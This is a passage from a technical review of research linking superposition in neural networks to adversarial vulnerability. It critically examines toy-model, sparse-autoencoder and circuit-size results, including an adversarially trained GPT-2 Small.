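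An attacker can change all 99 features by 0.05 each, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. The effects add up to 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99, which the bias reduces to a wheel reading of 0.79. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the reading by about 0.1, which the bias removes. Without overlaps, the attack would not affect the wheel reading.

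Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input length. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more than three times as vulnerable as a network without superposition. They hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain them without superposition.

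### Varying the overlap and the robustness

Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, to test cause and effect in both directions. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, which is the sum of all squared weights in W divided by 20. (A feature that the network represents adds about 1 to the sum.)

To change the amount of superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data that varied in how often each feature was active, from 100% to 10% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable. With the type of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. The one exception, which Gorton and Lewis could not explain, was a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged their features in pairs of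 opposite directions.

This experiment changes the data along with the superposition, so the data could have a separate effect. Gorton and Lewis argue that this effect should work against their result, since an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer open ReLUs to exploit.

To test the other direction, they retrained the networks with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs. The robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on the same kind of data. In the pair they examined most closely, the ordinary network's features overlapped about twice as much on average. But the robust networks often resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had already briefly tried adversarial training and found that removing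 superposition completely took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled the crowding more directly. In their artificial task, each input contains some evidence for every class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with few dimensions. When the layer had two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. When it had five, accuracy under attack fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty.

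They also derived the best attack from the overlaps. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change it in the direction

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ carries the input into the narrow layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attacks that a search program found pointed almost the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

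Image classifiers gave a more complicated result. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores, and varied the layer's width. The third column of the table shows how well the overlaps between classes predict which other classes' scores change under an attack of radius 2/255.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation with the attack | Natural (%) | Under attack (%) |
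|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

In a crowded layer, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. With ten dimensions, most of that pattern disappeared, but accuracy under attack stayed the same. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that a lack of capacity does not cause the vulnerability. It counts equally against the idea that overlap in this layer is the main cause. Attacks seem to exploit overlap where there is a lot of it and to use another weakness where there is little, possibly overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every vulnerable network has it.

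Reducing overlap therefore may not make an image classifier robust. The question for interpretability is whether making the classifier robust reduces the overlap. These transformers can't show whether it does, because none of them had adversarial training.

### Sparse autoencoders on robust image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so researchers cannot directly measure how much those features overlap. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of ResNet-18 networks, one ordinary and the others adversarially trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 5. Each autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. At every setting, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks with less error.

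They take this as evidence of less superposition, because crowded features are harder to separate, and write that they cannot think of another explanation. But an autoencoder also does better if the activity varies less. For example, if all the neurons in a layer carried the same number, a single feature would reconstruct the layer perfectly. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activity to the same average and spread, but this does not rule out the second explanation, since it leaves the correlations between neurons in place. A lower error shows that a few features describe the layer better, which is useful to someone trying to understand it, but the layer may also contain less information.

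They also counted the active features in attacked images. In the last layer, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by triggering many interfering features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. Single-step attacks often fool ordinary networks too, so a large rise in active features does not seem necessary for an attack to succeed. They did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, which might also activate extra features.

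### When robust training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with a different measure. They run a sparse autoencoder on a layer and work out each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

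Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Superposition is measured by dividing F by the number of neurons, and a layer has superposition if the result is above 1. In artificial networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

If attacks exploit superposition, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks of many sizes, using classification tasks with two to ten classes.

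| Network and task | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer of 8 neurons, MNIST | Fewer for any number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons, MNIST | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
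| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width | Early layers still lose some, late layers no longer gain |

Pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify than handwritten digits, also shifted the effect towards fewer features. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while a network already near its capacity loses some. The pattern is not perfectly regular. Moderate attacks sometimes raised the number of features and stronger ones then lowered it below the starting point, and some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. The researchers have no explanation for either irregularity.

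The results count against the idea that robust networks are easier to understand because they contain fewer features. Adversarial training makes the gradients of networks like these clearer on CIFAR-10, but here it also gave the late layers several times as many features. The new features may be closer to what people see, or perhaps only networks that lose features become easier to understand, and counting features cannot show which is true.

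### Whether the two results really conflict

Both studies trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18. One found less superposition after adversarial training, while the other found up to four times as many effective features in the late layers. Part of the disagreement could come from the measures, which can move in opposite directions.

One layer can have more effective features than another and also a lower reconstruction error, even when features don't overlap in either layer. Suppose two layers have 100 neurons each, and every feature has its own neuron. In the first layer, each image activates one of 100 features. In the second, every image activates the same ten features, at strengths that vary independently. The first layer has 100 effective features and the second has 10, but an autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time reconstructs the first layer perfectly and misses most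 of the variation in the second.

A rise in effective features also doesn't mean more superposition unless the features outnumber the neurons. In a wide network with an easy task, the number of features could double and they would still fit without overlapping. The main comparisons are relative to the ordinary network, so they don't show how often the features outnumbered the neurons. A fall is also ambiguous. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced effective features by up to half. They suggest that dropout makes a network store each feature in several neurons in case some are switched off. If so, individual neurons would be no easier to interpret.

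A simpler possible explanation is the difference between the datasets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same network has much less spare capacity on ImageNet. By the reasoning of Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training should then remove features, which would fit the lower error Gorton and Lewis found. The results for the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks also fit this explanation. If it is right, the conflict is limited to the late layers of networks that are large for their task. Applying both measures to the same networks on both datasets would test this.

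Large modern networks could belong to either group. They have far more neurons than a ResNet-18, but their broader tasks also give them more useful things to represent. Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition remains common even in the largest language models.

### Which features disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which help on normal inputs but can be destroyed by a small change to the input. The experiments use the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. A feature counts as removed if its direction vector is shorter than 0.01.

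When all the features were alike, adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than ordinary networks, and the dropped features tended to be the ones with more harmful overlaps. Elimadi tested four levels of sparsity, with each feature inactive between 78% and 90% of the time, and chose this range because the effect is consistent there. Both kinds of network drop most features when each is inactive 70% of the time or less, and keep all of them at 98% or more.

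The main experiment labels 100 features in advance, multiplying the values of 30 "robust" features by 6.0 and those of 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. The adversarially trained network kept only the 30 robust features at all four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

The two multipliers nearly guarantee the perfect match, so it is less impressive than it looks. The networks minimise squared error, and ignoring a large feature adds 30² = 900 times as much of it as ignoring a small one. Ignoring all 70 small features adds less than a tenth as much error as ignoring one large feature.

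The attacks are also large compared with the small features. Their radius is 10% of the average length of an input, and the large features make up nearly all of that length. When each feature is inactive 90% of the time, the radius is about 0.9. A typical input then has seven active small features, each with a value just under 0.2, and an attacker can erase all seven with a change of length 0.5. The active large features have values between 5.4 and 6, so the same attacker can change them only slightly.

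Keeping the small features also makes the network more fragile. If the directions are evenly spread and have length 1, and we ignore the ReLU, the toy network can magnify a change by a factor of up to its number of features per dimension, which is 5 with 100 features and 1.5 with 30. Dropping the small features cuts the largest squared error that such an attack can cause from about 20 to about 2, and adds an error of only about 0.25 on a typical input. Almost any successful training against these attacks would drop the small features.

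The experiment does show that small size alone is not the reason, since the ordinary network at the same sparsity keeps these features. But it leaves out the harder case of photographs, where Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features are useful enough for a classifier to rely on them. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy version is an approximation, partly because the network reconstructs its input instead of predicting classes. A harder test would weight errors on the small features 900 times as heavily, so that dropping either kind of feature raises the loss by the same amount, and then check which ones adversarial training removes.

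Even in this favourable case, the robust network still has superposition. It keeps 30 features in 20 dimensions, so some of them must overlap, and it tends to arrange them in opposite pairs.

### Features in a robust language model

Elimadi then experimented on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Starting from the published weights, one copy continued ordinary training on a billion tokens of web text. Six other copies trained on the same text, but part of their loss came from attacks that changed the vectors representing the input tokens. The main comparison uses the most robust copy, which got half of its loss from attacks of up to 10% of the average vector length. An attack raised this copy's loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary copy. These attacks do not correspond to rewording a sentence, so the copy is robust in a rather technical sense.

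The main task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The two copies did this with accuracies of 99.6% and 99.4%, so a difference inside the network is unlikely to come from one copy having lost the ability. However, accuracies this close to 100% could hide a difference in how much higher each copy scores the right name than the wrong one.

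Sparse autoencoders of the same size and sparsity reconstructed activity at one layer with 2.65% less error in the robust copy than in the ordinary one. On the naming task, the robust copy also had 26% fewer active autoencoder features at the relevant words (1,196 compared with 1,612). It took 276 features to account for 90% of the features' total estimated influence on the answer in the robust copy, and 343 in the ordinary one. These differences held for three separately trained pairs of autoencoders. The robust copy therefore has fewer features to inspect, but the influence is no more concentrated, because the 276 and 343 features are similar shares of the active ones (23% and 21%).

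Across the six robust copies, the number of active features fell steadily as robustness rose. The reconstruction error was lower in every robust copy than in the ordinary one, but it did not fall steadily. Elimadi also measured the activity without an autoencoder and found it more concentrated in a few directions in the more robust copies. This rules out the autoencoders as the source of the pattern, but it also supports the alternative explanation for the ImageNet results, that robust networks are easier to reconstruct because their activity varies less.

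### Why circuit size depends on the threshold

Fewer active features would matter less if the network still needed as many connections to do its task. To measure this, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections between the model's components by their estimated effect on the answer and scored circuits of increasing size. The altered prompts had the names swapped. A score of 1 means the circuit fully restores the preference for the right name.

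| Connections kept | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

To restore 90% of the behaviour, the robust copy needs 1,000 connections and the ordinary copy needs 4,000. At 95%, the robust copy needs 2,000 and the ordinary copy needs 16,000. But at 85% both need 1,000, and at 70% the ordinary copy needs fewer, 512 compared with 1,000.

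The reason is that the ordinary copy's curve climbs quickly to 0.87 and then stays almost level, gaining only four points between 1,000 and 8,000 connections. Where the curve is this flat, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in circuit size. With 1,000 connections, the robust copy scores only four points higher, but that puts it above the 90% line, which the ordinary copy doesn't reach until 4,000 connections.

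The ratios are also imprecise, because Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes. The true ratio at 90% could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. The score can also fall when connections are added. The robust copy scores 0.97 with 2,000 connections, 0.92 with 4,000 and 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust copy would need 8,000 connections and the ordinary copy 16,000, so the ratio would be two instead of the published eight.

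The right threshold depends on the purpose. From 85% upwards, Elimadi's minimum for a faithful circuit, the robust copy's circuit is never larger than the ordinary copy's. The result at 70% falls short of that minimum and is also unstable, since the robust copy had the smaller circuit at 70% in a second pair of models trained on different web text. Robustness helps little if someone only wants a rough idea of how the model picks a name. It is more useful for ruling out a hidden exception, which requires explaining the last few per cent of the behaviour. In the ordinary copy, these last few per cent are spread over thousands of connections with tiny effects. Overlapping features would produce many such effects, but nobody has traced these connections to check whether that is the cause.

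The advantage at high thresholds is fairly consistent. All six robust copies needed 1,000 or 2,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. In the second pair, the robust copy needed 1,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the ordinary copy needed 4,000 and 8,000. However, Elimadi compared all six robust copies with a single ordinary one, used one set of 200 prompts for the circuit tests, and did not measure how much the results vary between ordinary training runs.

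The difference may also come from the ranking method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Such estimates are more accurate when a network responds smoothly. If adversarial training makes the model smoother, the method may find the important connections more reliably, even if the smallest possible circuits are the same size. Researchers who use the method would benefit either way, but only a real difference in circuit size would mean that the computation is simpler. A second gradient method performed very badly on both copies, possibly because of a bug, so it could not serve as a check.

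Even the robust copy's circuit is large. It uses a thousand connections, 3% of the total, for the simple task of choosing between two names.

### Simpler because it does less

The robust copy did worse than the ordinary one on a second task, a drop that was not visible in the naming task. The model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The score is the total probability of later years minus that of the rest. The ordinary copy scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and among the robust copies the score generally fell as robustness rose.

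The robust copy also looks simpler here. It had 360 active features, compared with 563, and needed 2,000 connections at the 95% threshold, compared with 8,000. But each score is relative to the model's own full performance, so the robust copy's circuit only has to reproduce a weaker behaviour. Elimadi therefore does not count these figures as evidence that robustness simplifies circuits.

These results fit the idea that adversarial training makes a network drop features. If some of those features helped to compare years, losing them would leave the model with fewer parts to inspect but also make it worse at the task. An auditor would not want to simplify a model this way. The naming task is the only one in the study on which the two copies perform equally well.

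### What interval training might do

Certified training could affect features differently, because interval bounds can penalise features for sharing neurons even when their directions don't overlap. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along the perpendicular directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The features do not interfere, so changing both inputs by up to ε changes each rebuilt feature by at most ε. But interval bound propagation ignores the minus sign and gives a limit of 2ε. If each feature has its own neuron, the limit is exactly ε.

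Training on interval bounds should therefore favour features that line up with single neurons, which would help people who study networks neuron by neuron. Adversarial training does not favour either arrangement in this example, because both are equally hard to attack.

This prediction comes from a linear example, and none of the studies in this section tests it. Banerjee and colleagues examined single neurons in certified networks, but they measured how many neurons a robustness proof needs, not whether each one represents a single feature. Interval training could also tighten its bounds by dropping features. Either explanation would fit the low number of active neurons in certified networks. Either would also fit their lower natural accuracy, because a network that gives every feature its own neuron has room for fewer features.
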